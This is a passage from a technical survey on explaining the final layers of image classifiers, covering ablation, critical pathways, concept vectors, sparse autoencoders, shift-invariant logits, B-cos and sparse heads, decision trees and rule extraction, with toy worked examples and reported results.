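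Here $r$ compensates for the loss because the deletion stops it from subtracting 1 from the score. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this mechanism in Gemma-2-9B, a language model, where a later component opposes an earlier one and stops when the earlier one is deleted. That isn't evidence about image classifiers, but the example shows that a dense layer can do the same.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found signs of redundancy in a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6%. Deleting the most important unit in the first layer reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while deleting another reduced it by only 1.4. Deleting two units together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from deleting each alone, as with $p$ and $q$.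 One deletion lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

In larger networks, deleting a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places and deleted a convolutional unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Deleting the ten units in the last convolutional layer that were most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random units made almost no difference.

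Dhamdhere and colleagues looked at individual predictions instead, using 100 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters in its hidden layers. For each photograph, they separately deleted each of the ten filters with the highest conductance. The drop in the logit had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.07 with activation alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours gradient times activation, because deleting one filter is much like taking a gradient. That is fair, but it also means that conductance is not the best predictor of the effect of a single deletion. For $p$ and $q$, gradient times activation is zero, which matches the effect of deleting either one alone but not the effect of deleting both.

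The filters with high conductance did matter as a group. Deleting an average of 3.7 of them was enough to change the prediction, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten deletions.

Completeness guarantees that the attributions give the right total only when we delete a whole layer. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well attributions predict the effect of deleting part of a layer. In a digit classifier, they reset the 10% of units in a convolutional layer whose activations differed most from the reference. For the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 with conductance, 255.1 with DeepLIFT using the Rescale rule everywhere, and 145.7 with DeepLIFT using the RevealCancel rule in the dense layers. RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately, so much of the error probably came from units cancelling each other in the dense layers.

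The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. Zhou and colleagues set a unit's weights and bias to zero, while Shrikumar and colleagues reset the unit to its activation for a black image. If $h_2$ in the small network averages 1.5 over the training images, setting it to zero raises the score by 2, but setting it to its average raises the score by only 0.5.

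### Critical pathways

A list of important units does not show which of them suffice together. Research on critical pathways looks for a small set of units that preserves the network's output for one image. With $m$ as a list of ones for the units to keep and zeros for the rest, the search is

$$\min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(z_c(x),\ z_c(x; m)\big)\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ units kept},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the original and the reduced network's output. An earlier method, distillation guided routing, removed about 87% of VGG-16's units without changing the prediction. It gives each unit an adjustable gate and penalises open gates.

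*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a set is not necessarily the one the network used. Deleting active units can switch on units that were off for the image, and these can produce the same output through a different pathway.

For example, let $p = q = 1$ in the first layer, and let the second layer compute $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) = 1$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - 2p) = 0$. The score is $u + v = 1$, and all of it passes through $p$ and $u$. If only $q$ and $v$ are kept, removing $p$ raises $v$ to 1, so the score is still 1. The search would accept this pair as readily as $p$ and $u$, even though $v$ outputs 0 in the full network.

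To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to avoid deleting silent units. They ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had originally been silent. This proves that preserving the output is not enough, but it doesn't prove that ordinary pruning keeps so many silent units. With distillation guided routing, when all gates started fully open, only about 8% of the kept units had originally been silent.

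Their alternative ranks units by contribution and keeps the highest. One version measures contribution as the absolute value of gradient times activation, and another integrates the gradient as the unit's activation grows from zero. Both versions give units with zero activation a contribution of zero, and both select $p$ and $u$ in the example.

To check the selected pathways, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the class score using only the selected pathway. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the units removed, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Pathways chosen by pruning produced images resembling noise, except when distillation guided routing started with open gates.

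However, an inactive unit can also contribute to the decision. In the saturation example from the section on gradients, a hidden unit lowers the score until a feature appears and turns it off. A pathway of active units omits this unit because it is off. Conductance includes it if the unit is on for the baseline input, because conductance accounts for the change in the unit's activation from 1 to 0. With an output weight of −1, the unit then has a conductance of +1.

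### Breaking a decision down layer by layer

A pathway can still contain thousands of units. In *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead build a small tree of features. They start with the class score, multiply each activation in the last convolutional layer by the score's gradient with respect to it, and average the products over each feature map. They keep the few maps with the highest averages, find the position in each that contributed most, and treat the activation there as a new score to decompose. In their example, which keeps three maps at each step, "person" breaks down into a face and a hand, and the face into eyes, nose and lower jaw.

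They compared the contributions in VGG-16 with the effect of replacing one feature map at a time by its average activation. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.985 for the step from the class score to the last convolutional layer and fell to 0.895 for the step between the two earliest stages. Testing one map at a time favours methods that use gradient times activation, as this one does, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A network that kept only the 16 strongest maps at each decomposition agreed with the original on almost all images.

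The most convincing example is a dog that VGG-16 classified as a cat with a probability of 99%. In the tree, one map in the last convolutional layer accounted for 32.3% of the score, and its main source one stage earlier was a map that responded to cats' ears. When Cheng and colleagues covered the dog's ear, the network classified the image as a dog with a probability of 65%, which confirmed that the ear had caused the error.

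However, the tree doesn't show what happens inside the head. It goes straight from the class score to the last convolutional layer, leaving out all 8,192 of VGG-16's hidden dense units. These would be easy to add. We could divide the logit among the last 4,096 units, then a chosen unit's sum among the 4,096 units before it, and so on down to the feature maps. Each step would be exact apart from a bias, because an active unit is a weighted sum of its inputs.

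Deciding how much to leave out is difficult. In the small network, a tree with one branch would show that $h_1$ added 3 to the score and that the first feature activated $h_1$, but it would omit the −2 from $h_2$. Dense layers may spread a score over too many units for three branches to represent it well.

### What does a unit respond to?

After identifying a unit that matters, we still have to find out what it detects. Activation maximisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes an artificial image until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Without restrictions, the search tends to find patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to people. Khakzar and colleagues therefore required the activation to stay high under small transformations of the image.

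A simpler method is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most. For a convolutional unit, one can cut out the region where its feature map is strongest, as Zhou and colleagues did. A fully connected unit has a single activation for the whole image instead of a map, so its top photographs don't show which part of each image activated it. For a unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, HiResCAM can compute exactly how much each location contributed. The unit's sum before the ReLU is linear in the feature maps, so we can group its terms by cell, as we did for a logit.

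Both methods show what activates the unit, but not how the network used it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that the images with the highest activation are not always those where the unit matters most to the prediction. They instead choose example images by the unit's relevance for a class, so the same unit can have different examples for "dog" and for another class.

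Their main method, concept relevance propagation, limits the backward pass of LRP to chosen units. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes the restriction as a filter. With the basic rule, it is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \delta_j\,\frac{q_{j,i}}{s_j}\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 for the chosen units and 0 for all others. In the small network, choosing $h_1$ keeps only the +6 and −3 that LRP sends back through that unit. So the method splits one heat map into several, and each shows where the evidence for one unit came from.

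In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heat map highlighted the bird's head. The separate maps showed that units for a red spot and black eyes responded there, while units for dots responded to the body and had the most relevance overall. Achtibat and colleagues chose these names after looking at the example images, so they are interpretations. In VGG-16, they traced a unit they called "animal on branch" back to earlier-layer units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

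These examples use convolutional units. The same filter works in a dense layer, but the result then depends on the LRP rules used in the layers below. If those rules use only positive contributions, the maps for two different dense units can become nearly identical, as the maps for two classes did.

### When units and concepts do not match

A unit may have no single meaning. In Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier, deleting the most important unit reduced accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Units with a clear meaning are also not necessarily the important ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that units critical to a network's computation were as likely to have an ambiguous response as a clear one. Zhou and colleagues found that selective units were more important for the accuracy of single classes, but *Analyzing biological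 and artificial neural networks* reports a correlation of only about 0.22 between selectivity and this kind of importance.

A concept can also be spread over several units. Suppose fur adds 1 each to the units $u_1$ and $u_2$, while wheels add 1 each to $u_1$ and $u_3$, and the cat logit is

$$z = u_1 + u_2 - 2u_3.$$

Fur then raises the logit by 2 and wheels lower it by 1. But for a photograph that contains only wheels, $u_1$ contributes +1 to the logit. The top images for $u_1$ would include both cats and trucks, and someone who looked only at this unit might conclude that the network had detected fur. Wheels correspond to the direction (1, 0, 1) in activation space, not to any one unit.

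### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way to test such directions, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in a chosen layer. The direction from the random images towards the concept is the concept activation vector $v$. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is the logit's rate of change in that direction:

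$$S_c(x) = \nabla_h z_c(x)\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a score near 1 means the concept pushes images towards the class, a low score means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

In the wheels example, the sensitivity of "cat" is (1, 1, −2) · (1, 0, 1) = −1, the correct total effect. But the TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept that barely raises the logit of every image gets the same score of 1 as one that dominates the decision. A positive sensitivity also doesn't show that the concept was present in a given photograph.

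*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that if only one linear layer follows the layer being tested, the gradient is the same for every image. The sensitivity is then the dot product of the class's weights and the concept vector, so the method's score can only be 0 or 1. This applies to ResNet-50's pooled features and to the last hidden layer of VGG-16. At the small network's hidden layer, the gradient is always (3, −1), so a concept with the direction (1, 1) gets a score of 1 and one with the direction (1, 4) gets 0. At the network's input features, the gradient depends on which hidden units are active, so scores between 0 and 1 are possible.

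Aslam and colleagues use this to save computation. Across four architectures and five datasets, agreement between the scores at this point and those up to four layers earlier was mostly above 0.75, where 1 means identical scores. This agreement is useful but not close, since the scores can still differ by up to 0.25 on average. If the later scores are all 0 or 1, even a layer with a score of 0.5 for every concept would reach an agreement of 0.5.

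The concept vector may also be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual linear classifier, a support vector machine, can give arbitrary TCAV scores, because the direction that best separates two sets of images may not be the direction of the concept. Aslam and colleagues use a simpler vector that amounts to the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and report much less variation between runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors can mix related concepts and depend on where a concept appears in the image. Position matters especially for VGG-16's head because its input is flattened, so stripes at the top and bottom of an image activate different features.

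### Sparse autoencoders and concept circuits

TCAV can test only concepts that the user thinks of. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without a list of concepts. They are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$h = d_0 + \sum_m f_m d_m + e.$$

Here $d_0$ is a constant, the $d_m$ are the learned directions, the $f_m$ are their strengths, most of which are zero, and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The collection can contain more directions than the layer has units. If the layer feeds the logits directly, we can substitute this sum into the formula for the logit:

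$$z_c = b_c + w_c\cdot d_0 + \sum_m f_m\,(w_c\cdot d_m) + w_c\cdot e.$$

Every direction now has an exact contribution. In the example with three units, a photograph with both fur and wheels has the activations (2, 1, 1). An autoencoder that found the two directions would assign +2 to fur and −1 to wheels, which removes the confusion over $u_1$. The last term must be included because a small error in the activations can matter if the class has large weights on the affected units.

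With several layers, one can also study how concepts in one layer activate concepts in the next. These concepts and the connections between them form a circuit. Cheng and colleagues' trees and Achtibat and colleagues' graphs are early circuits that use single units as concepts.

For convolutional classifiers, this research is at an early stage. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies autoencoders to a network whose convolutional blocks have parallel branches. It reports progress in understanding how branches specialise and gives examples of features spread across layers, but says an overall picture of the network is still missing. It cites 2024 studies of the network's early layers and of its last convolutional block, mixed5b. This last block is the most relevant to the head because only pooling and one dense layer follow it. Pooling is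 linear, so the formula above applies to the average strength of each direction.

However, the choice of directions is not unique. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). Two autoencoders could therefore divide the same logit among different concepts, and each set of contributions, with its error term, would add up to the correct score.

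## Can the layers be built or trained to be easier to explain?

Two autoencoders can divide the same logit differently, and the logit is partly arbitrary. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so many heads produce exactly the same probabilities, and their attributions can differ even in sign. A different training loss removes some of this arbitrariness. One can also replace the head with something simpler, such as a short list of weights, a tree or a set of rules.

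### The same probabilities from different weights

Suppose two features each have an activation of 1 and the head has no biases. The second head below adds (−3, 0) to each class's weights.

| | Cat weights | Dog weights | Contributions to cat | Contributions to cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Second head | −1, 0 | −3, 2 | −1, 0 | 2, −2 |

Both logits fall from 2 to −1, so each class keeps its probability of 50%. The probabilities for any other image also stay the same, because the change lowers both logits by three times the first feature's activation. But the first feature, which counted for "cat" before the change, now counts against it.

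In general, we can add any vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class. Each logit then changes by $\Delta\cdot a$, and the change cancels in the difference between two classes:

$$(w_c + \Delta)\cdot a - (w_d + \Delta)\cdot a = (w_c - w_d)\cdot a .$$

With the biases included, this difference is the logarithm of $p_c/p_d$, so it depends only on the probabilities. The last column of the table is therefore the same for both heads.

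Subtracting the mean weights of all $K$ classes works too, because the mean also shifts by $\Delta$. The mean is (1, 1) in the first head and (−2, 1) in the second, and subtracting it leaves the cat weights at (1, −1) in both. The centred logit again depends only on the probabilities:

$$z_c - \frac1K\sum_m z_m = \log p_c - \frac1K\sum_m \log p_m .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues' advice to subtract the mean contribution over all classes has this effect.

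The two remedies explain different things. Suppose fur has a weight of 1 for both "tabby" and "tiger cat" and −1 for "truck". Its weight is then 0 in the difference between the tabby and tiger cat logits, but 2/3 in the tabby logit after we subtract the mean of the three classes. The difference shows why the network scored one cat above the other, while the centred logit mostly shows why it classified the image as a cat.

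A third option is to explain $\log p_c$. Its gradient with respect to the features is $w_c - \sum_m p_m w_m$, so it compares class $c$ mainly with the classes that have high predicted probabilities. This also removes the ambiguity, but the gradient shrinks toward zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, like the gradient of $p_c$.

Ordinary training does little to determine the shift. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss for class $c$'s weights is $(p_c - t_c)\,a$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean weights at their random starting values. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, pulls the mean towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, so they can move the mean, and the loss does not move it back.

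### Two losses for the same frozen network

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, studied how much the training of the last layer affects explanations. They took networks that others had already trained or that they had trained themselves, froze everything below the head, and trained new heads on ImageNet. One set of heads used cross-entropy. The other used binary cross-entropy, which turns each logit into a separate probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and treats every class as a yes-or-no question:

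$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \big[t_c\log\sigma(z_c) + (1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(z_c))\big].$$

This loss is sensitive to a shift. In the example above, the second head would lower the sigmoid probability of "cat" from 88% to 27%. Adding evidence for every class also raises the loss, because all but one of the classes are wrong.

To score the explanations, Gairola and colleagues built 500 grids of 3×3 photographs, with the nine photographs in each grid taken from different classes. They computed a map for each class and measured the share of its positive values that fell inside that class's photograph. A uniform map would score 11.1%.

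First they constructed two heads that differ only by a shift. The heads give identical probabilities for every image, but their LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Our example shows the same effect if the first feature comes from a cat on the left of the picture and the second from a dog on the right. The first head's cat map has all its positive values on the left, so it scores 100%. If we add (0, 3) to both classes, the cat contributions become 2 and 3. Only 2 of the total 5 is then on the left, so the score drops to 40%.

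The trained heads also differed greatly. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with the LRP composite used in the paper. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO are ways of training a network without labels.

| Frozen network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, binary | Localisation, cross-entropy | Localisation, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
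| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |

So two heads with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well their maps are localised. The first row matters because most classifiers in use were trained on labels. Even with the better loss, about two thirds of the positive relevance fell on the wrong photographs.

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and gradient times input improved consistently only for B-cos networks, a design described below, and had mixed results for ordinary networks trained without labels.

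Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that the shift is the cause, but the two constructed heads show only what a shift can do. If they ran LIME on softmax probabilities, as is usual, a shift cannot have affected the LIME maps. Binary cross-entropy also makes a head learn different weights, because the head has to reject each wrong class separately. Centring the weights of the cross-entropy heads and scoring their maps again would show how much of the gap comes from the shift alone.

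### B-cos layers

Gairola and colleagues also tried heads with two and three layers. For these they used B-cos layers, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a replacement for the usual dense layer with a ReLU. Unit $j$ computes

$$h_j = |\cos(a, w_j)|^{B-1}\; w_j\cdot a .$$

The cosine measures how well the input lines up with the unit's weights. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With $B = 1$ the layer computes an ordinary weighted sum, and with $B = 2$ it multiplies that sum by the absolute value of the cosine.

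For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and $B = 2$ outputs 5 for the input (3, 4), which points in the same direction as the weights, because the weighted sum is 5 and the cosine is 1. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its weighted sum is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is only 1.8. A unit can produce a large output only for inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data.

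For a given image, the cosines are fixed, so a B-cos layer acts as a matrix with rows $|\cos(a,w_j)|^{B-1}\,w_j$, and consecutive layers act as the product of their matrices. This product resembles the effective weights of a ReLU head, except that each unit is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of being switched on or off. There are no biases to distribute among the features, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the logit.

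That sum is only one way to divide the output. For the input (4, 3), the example unit has a cosine of 0.96 and an output of 4.61, and the two features contribute 2.30 each. But removing the first feature lowers the output by 2.69, and removing the second lowers it by 3.17. These drops differ from the contributions because the equal split treats the cosine as fixed, but removing a feature changes the cosine too.

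In ordinary ResNet-50 networks, the three-layer heads were more accurate than a single linear layer, and their integrated gradients explanations were better localised.

| Frozen network | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Localisation, one layer | Localisation, three B-cos layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
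| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

With a B-cos vision transformer trained by DINO, accuracy rose from 77.3% with one layer to 78.2% with two and 79.7% with three. Localisation rose from 80.3% with one layer to 82.1% with two and 83.4% with three.

Ordinary ReLU layers also improved accuracy, but on the ImageNet grids they often made localisation worse. On COCO, a set of photographs with several labelled objects each, both kinds of layer improved localisation, though the results with Grad-CAM were inconsistent.

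These heads are easier to explain than VGG-16's because Gairola and colleagues apply the classifier to each cell of the last feature maps separately and then average the logits. The hidden layers can combine features within a cell but never mix different cells, so the final logit is an exact average of the cells' logits, as it was for ResNet-50's linear head.

### A better map or a different classifier?

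A higher localisation score does not show that a map is more faithful. The two heads with scores of 65.7% and 11.9% give the same probabilities for every image, so the lower score can't mean that one network's decisions have a worse basis. The maps differ because each explains its own head's raw logit, which contains an arbitrary part.

A faithful map also has to show any evidence the classifier used from outside the object, such as the water around the boats in Draelos and Carin's example. The trained binary heads localise better partly because they are different classifiers, with weights more specific to each class. Their maps explain little about how the cross-entropy head on the same network produced its output.

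Gairola and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring fidelity. They deleted the pixels that each map ranked as least important and recorded how long the prediction held. With ordinary ResNet-50 networks, the binary heads were consistently more stable under LRP, but results were mixed under the other methods. Even a clear advantage would be hard to interpret, because the test compares two classifiers as well as two maps, and one classifier may be less sensitive to missing pixels.

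None of this is a drawback for someone who is still choosing a head. The binary loss lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point in the table above, and it makes the logit meaningful on its own, since zero corresponds to a probability of one half. But someone who has to explain a network already in use can't rely on the new head's maps.

The same distinction applies to sparse heads, trees and rules. If one of these simple models makes the predictions, reading it explains them. If the original network stays in use, the simple model only describes it, as LIME's linear model does, but for all images rather than one. How well it explains the network then depends on how often the two give the same answer and whether they do so for the same reasons.

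### Sparse linear heads

ResNet-50's head is linear, so every feature's contribution is known, but each class has 2,048 of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained network up to its pooled features and fitted a new linear head in which most weights are zero. They used the elastic net, a standard method from statistics, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

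$$\lambda\sum_{c,k}\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{c,k}^2 + \alpha\,|w_{c,k}|\Big].$$

The absolute values push weights all the way to zero. The squares keep one feature from excluding others that usually occur with it, so such features tend to enter the head together. Starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it step by step produces a series of heads, from empty to dense, and the user picks a compromise. Fitting the whole series for ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics card.

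The penalty also discourages the shift, because adding 3 to one feature's weight in all thousand classes would leave the probabilities unchanged but turn hundreds of zeros into threes, making the penalty much larger. Wong and colleagues rescale every feature to a mean of zero before fitting, so each contribution is measured relative to the average image. A feature with a positive weight therefore counts against the class when an image has less of it than average.

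For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, though accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. The loss was larger on a dataset of ten kinds of places, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

An alternative is to keep the dense head unchanged and examine only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ten largest weights for each class and, separately, only the remaining weights.

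| ImageNet head | All weights | Ten largest only | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the dense head, the ten largest weights and the remaining 2,038 classify about equally well on their own, so listing only the ten largest omits much of what the head can use. The sparse head depends almost entirely on its ten largest weights. This contrast varies between networks. In a wider one, the dense head's ten largest weights alone reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for all its weights.

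Fewer features also made it easier for people to predict the network's behaviour. Crowd workers saw pictures of five features that the head used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse head and 36% for the dense one; guessing would give 33%. The network had been trained to resist small malicious changes to images, which makes pictures of its features clearer. The sparse head also used only 39 features per class, compared with the dense head's 2,048, so the result mainly reflects how much of each head the workers could see. This supports using sparse heads, but it doesn't show that the features themselves are easier to understand.

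The short list is useful for finding errors. For more than 30% of the sparse head's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. The workers also named patterns that the features responded to, and adding some of these patterns to photographs changed the prediction. Adding a chain-link fence changed it to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

These edits fooled the original dense head only in some cases, so a finding about the sparse head is a hypothesis about the dense one. In a test on text, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse head of a language model had correctly classified as toxic. The sparse head then classified 74.4% of the altered comments as non-toxic, compared with 62.2% for the original head.

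Two heads with similar accuracy can still give different answers for many images. With accuracies of 74.0% and 72.2%, they could agree on 98.2% of images if they made nearly the same mistakes, or on only 46.3% if they never made a mistake on the same image. Two heads that use the same features are probably near the top of that range. But even heads that agree can weight those features differently. Suppose fur and whiskers always occur together. A dense head might give each a weight of 1, while a sparse head gives fur a weight of 2 and ignores whiskers. The two heads would always agree on ordinary photographs, but whiskers would contribute only to the dense head's answers.

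### Decision trees made from class weights

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turns the last dense layer into a neural-backed decision tree. The method scales the weight vectors of all classes to the same length and repeatedly joins the most similar ones, so classes with similar weights end up on neighbouring branches. Each branch gets the average of the weight vectors of all its classes. At each fork, the head scores both branches and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path.

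Each fork compares two groups of classes, so the explanation is a series of comparisons. It can show, for example, that the network scored "animal" far above "vehicle" but gave two breeds of dog similar scores. Adding the same vector to all the class weights does not change the difference in score at a fork, because both branches change equally.

However, adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the shape of the tree. Let the weights be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (3, 0) for truck. Cat and truck point in the same direction, so the method joins them first. If we add (−2, 0) to every class, the weights become (−1, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 0). The method now joins cat and dog first, although the head gives the same probabilities.

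The tree can also predict a different class from the original head. Suppose the logits of three classes are 4, 0 and 3, and the first two classes share a branch. Softmax in the original head gives the first class 72%. In the tree, the second class's low logit pulls the shared branch's score down to (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the third class gets 73%.

Wan and colleagues therefore train the network with an additional loss that rewards correct probabilities in the tree. The resulting trees are about as accurate as the original networks. On ImageNet, an EfficientNet scored 77.2% with its ordinary head and 76.6% as a tree, while ResNet-18 rose from 60.8% to 61.3%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 improved from 75.9% to 77.1%. A classic decision tree on the same kind of features reached 64.5%.

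But the extra training changes the weights and possibly the features below the head, so the finished tree explains a new network, not the original. For the EfficientNet, given only the two accuracies, the tree could agree with the original network on anywhere from 53.8% to 99.4% of images.

A tree also does little to reduce the size of the head. With 1,000 classes it has 999 forks, and each fork still weighs all the features that enter the head. The tree simplifies the order of the decisions, but to find out why an image went left at a certain fork, we still need to apply the attributions from the earlier sections to the difference between the two branches.

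The names of the forks are guesses. Wan and colleagues look up the classes below a fork in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning, and use the closest term that covers them all. A fork with cats and dogs below it is named "mammal". Some forks have no such term, such as one that groups fish with boats because both appear in water. *SegNBDT* (2020), which extends the method to labelling the individual pixels of an image, lists this guesswork as a major limitation, since nothing in the input confirms that a fork separates, say, animals from vehicles.

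Wan and colleagues do offer indirect evidence. They tested the trees on images of animals and vehicles from classes absent from the training data, such as turtles, and checked whether the relevant fork sorted them correctly. The trees outperformed the original networks by at least 8 percentage points, and by 16 when separating carnivores from hoofed animals. So those forks capture something general, although it could be a typical background rather than the animal.

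### Rules from the last feature maps

A rule set goes further and replaces the weighted sums with logic. The best-known recent system for convolutional networks is *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023). It runs the training images through a trained network such as VGG-16. For each image, it reduces every feature map of the last convolutional layer to 1 if the kernel responded strongly and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M then learns rules with exceptions that predict the class from these values.

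A rule might classify an image as a bathroom if kernel 52 is active and kernel 17 is not. A labelling step compares each kernel's active regions with named objects, so that "kernel 52" becomes "bathtub". The prediction comes with a list of the rules that applied as its justification.

In VGG-16, 512 ones and zeros replace the 25,088 activations that enter the original head. This removes all information about position and most of the information about strength. In the toy classifier from the start, the cat logit is fur minus wheels. If a feature counts as active above 1, the rule "cat if fur and not wheels" gives the right answer for fur of 2.0 and wheels of 0.5. For fur of 2.0 and wheels of 1.9, the original head still predicts "cat" by a small margin, but the rule no longer applies because wheels also count as active.

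In an early workshop paper, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta present the justification as an explanation of the convolutional network's own predictions. How well it explains them depends on how closely the rules agree with the original head, and on which labels the algorithm learns from. Rules learned to reproduce the network's predictions describe its head at least approximately, but rules learned to predict the true classes don't depend on the head and would be the same even if the signs of all the weights in the last layer were flipped.

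Later versions mostly try to make the rule sets shorter and more accurate. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) first groups kernels whose feature maps are similar, so one condition can stand for several kernels. Another approach, Elite BackProp, trains the network so that only a few kernels respond to each class. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid rule sets that are too large for people to follow.

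Rule sets are often less accurate than the network they come from. To narrow this gap, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, train the network with a loss that pushes each kernel's output close to 0 or 1, so that rounding it afterwards loses less information. As with the trees, the gain comes from changing the network. Compared with earlier methods, accuracy rose by 9% and the rule sets shrank by 53% on average. The rules' accuracy came within 3% of the convolutional network's.

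By 2025 researchers had also applied the idea to vision transformers. *Symbolic rule extraction from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers* uses the rule set as the decision layer and reports 5.14% better accuracy than the standard transformer. A model that is more accurate than the original must disagree with it on some images, so this result is evidence that the rules classify well, but not that they explain the standard transformer's decisions.

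The table compares the three replacements. The last column gives the range of agreement that the accuracies allow, and the true values may lie anywhere within that range.

| Replacement | What there is to read | Accuracy, original and replacement | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse head, ResNet-50 | 20 to 30 weights per class | 74.0%, 72.2% | 46.3% to 98.2% |
| Tree, EfficientNet | 999 forks, each with all features | 77.2%, 76.6% | 53.8% to 99.4% |
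| Rules with sparse filters | rule sets 53% smaller than before | about 3% apart | at most about 97% |

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules extracted after training never match the network exactly, because they approximate a continuous model. It proposes networks that we can read directly as formulas in a logic where truth values range from 0 to 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, "$a_1$ and $a_2$" has the value $\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the hidden unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$ from the section on gradients computes exactly this value, so we can read it as "and".

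A unit with weights of 0.73 and −1.9 can't be read so simply. The paper states a condition under which a neuron corresponds exactly to a formula, and it bounds and measures the error for networks that don't meet that condition everywhere. This solves the problem of fidelity for networks built this way, but the formulas can still be too large for anyone to follow. A formula for one unit of VGG-16's first dense layer, for example, could involve 25,088 activations.

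## How can fidelity to the full prediction be tested?

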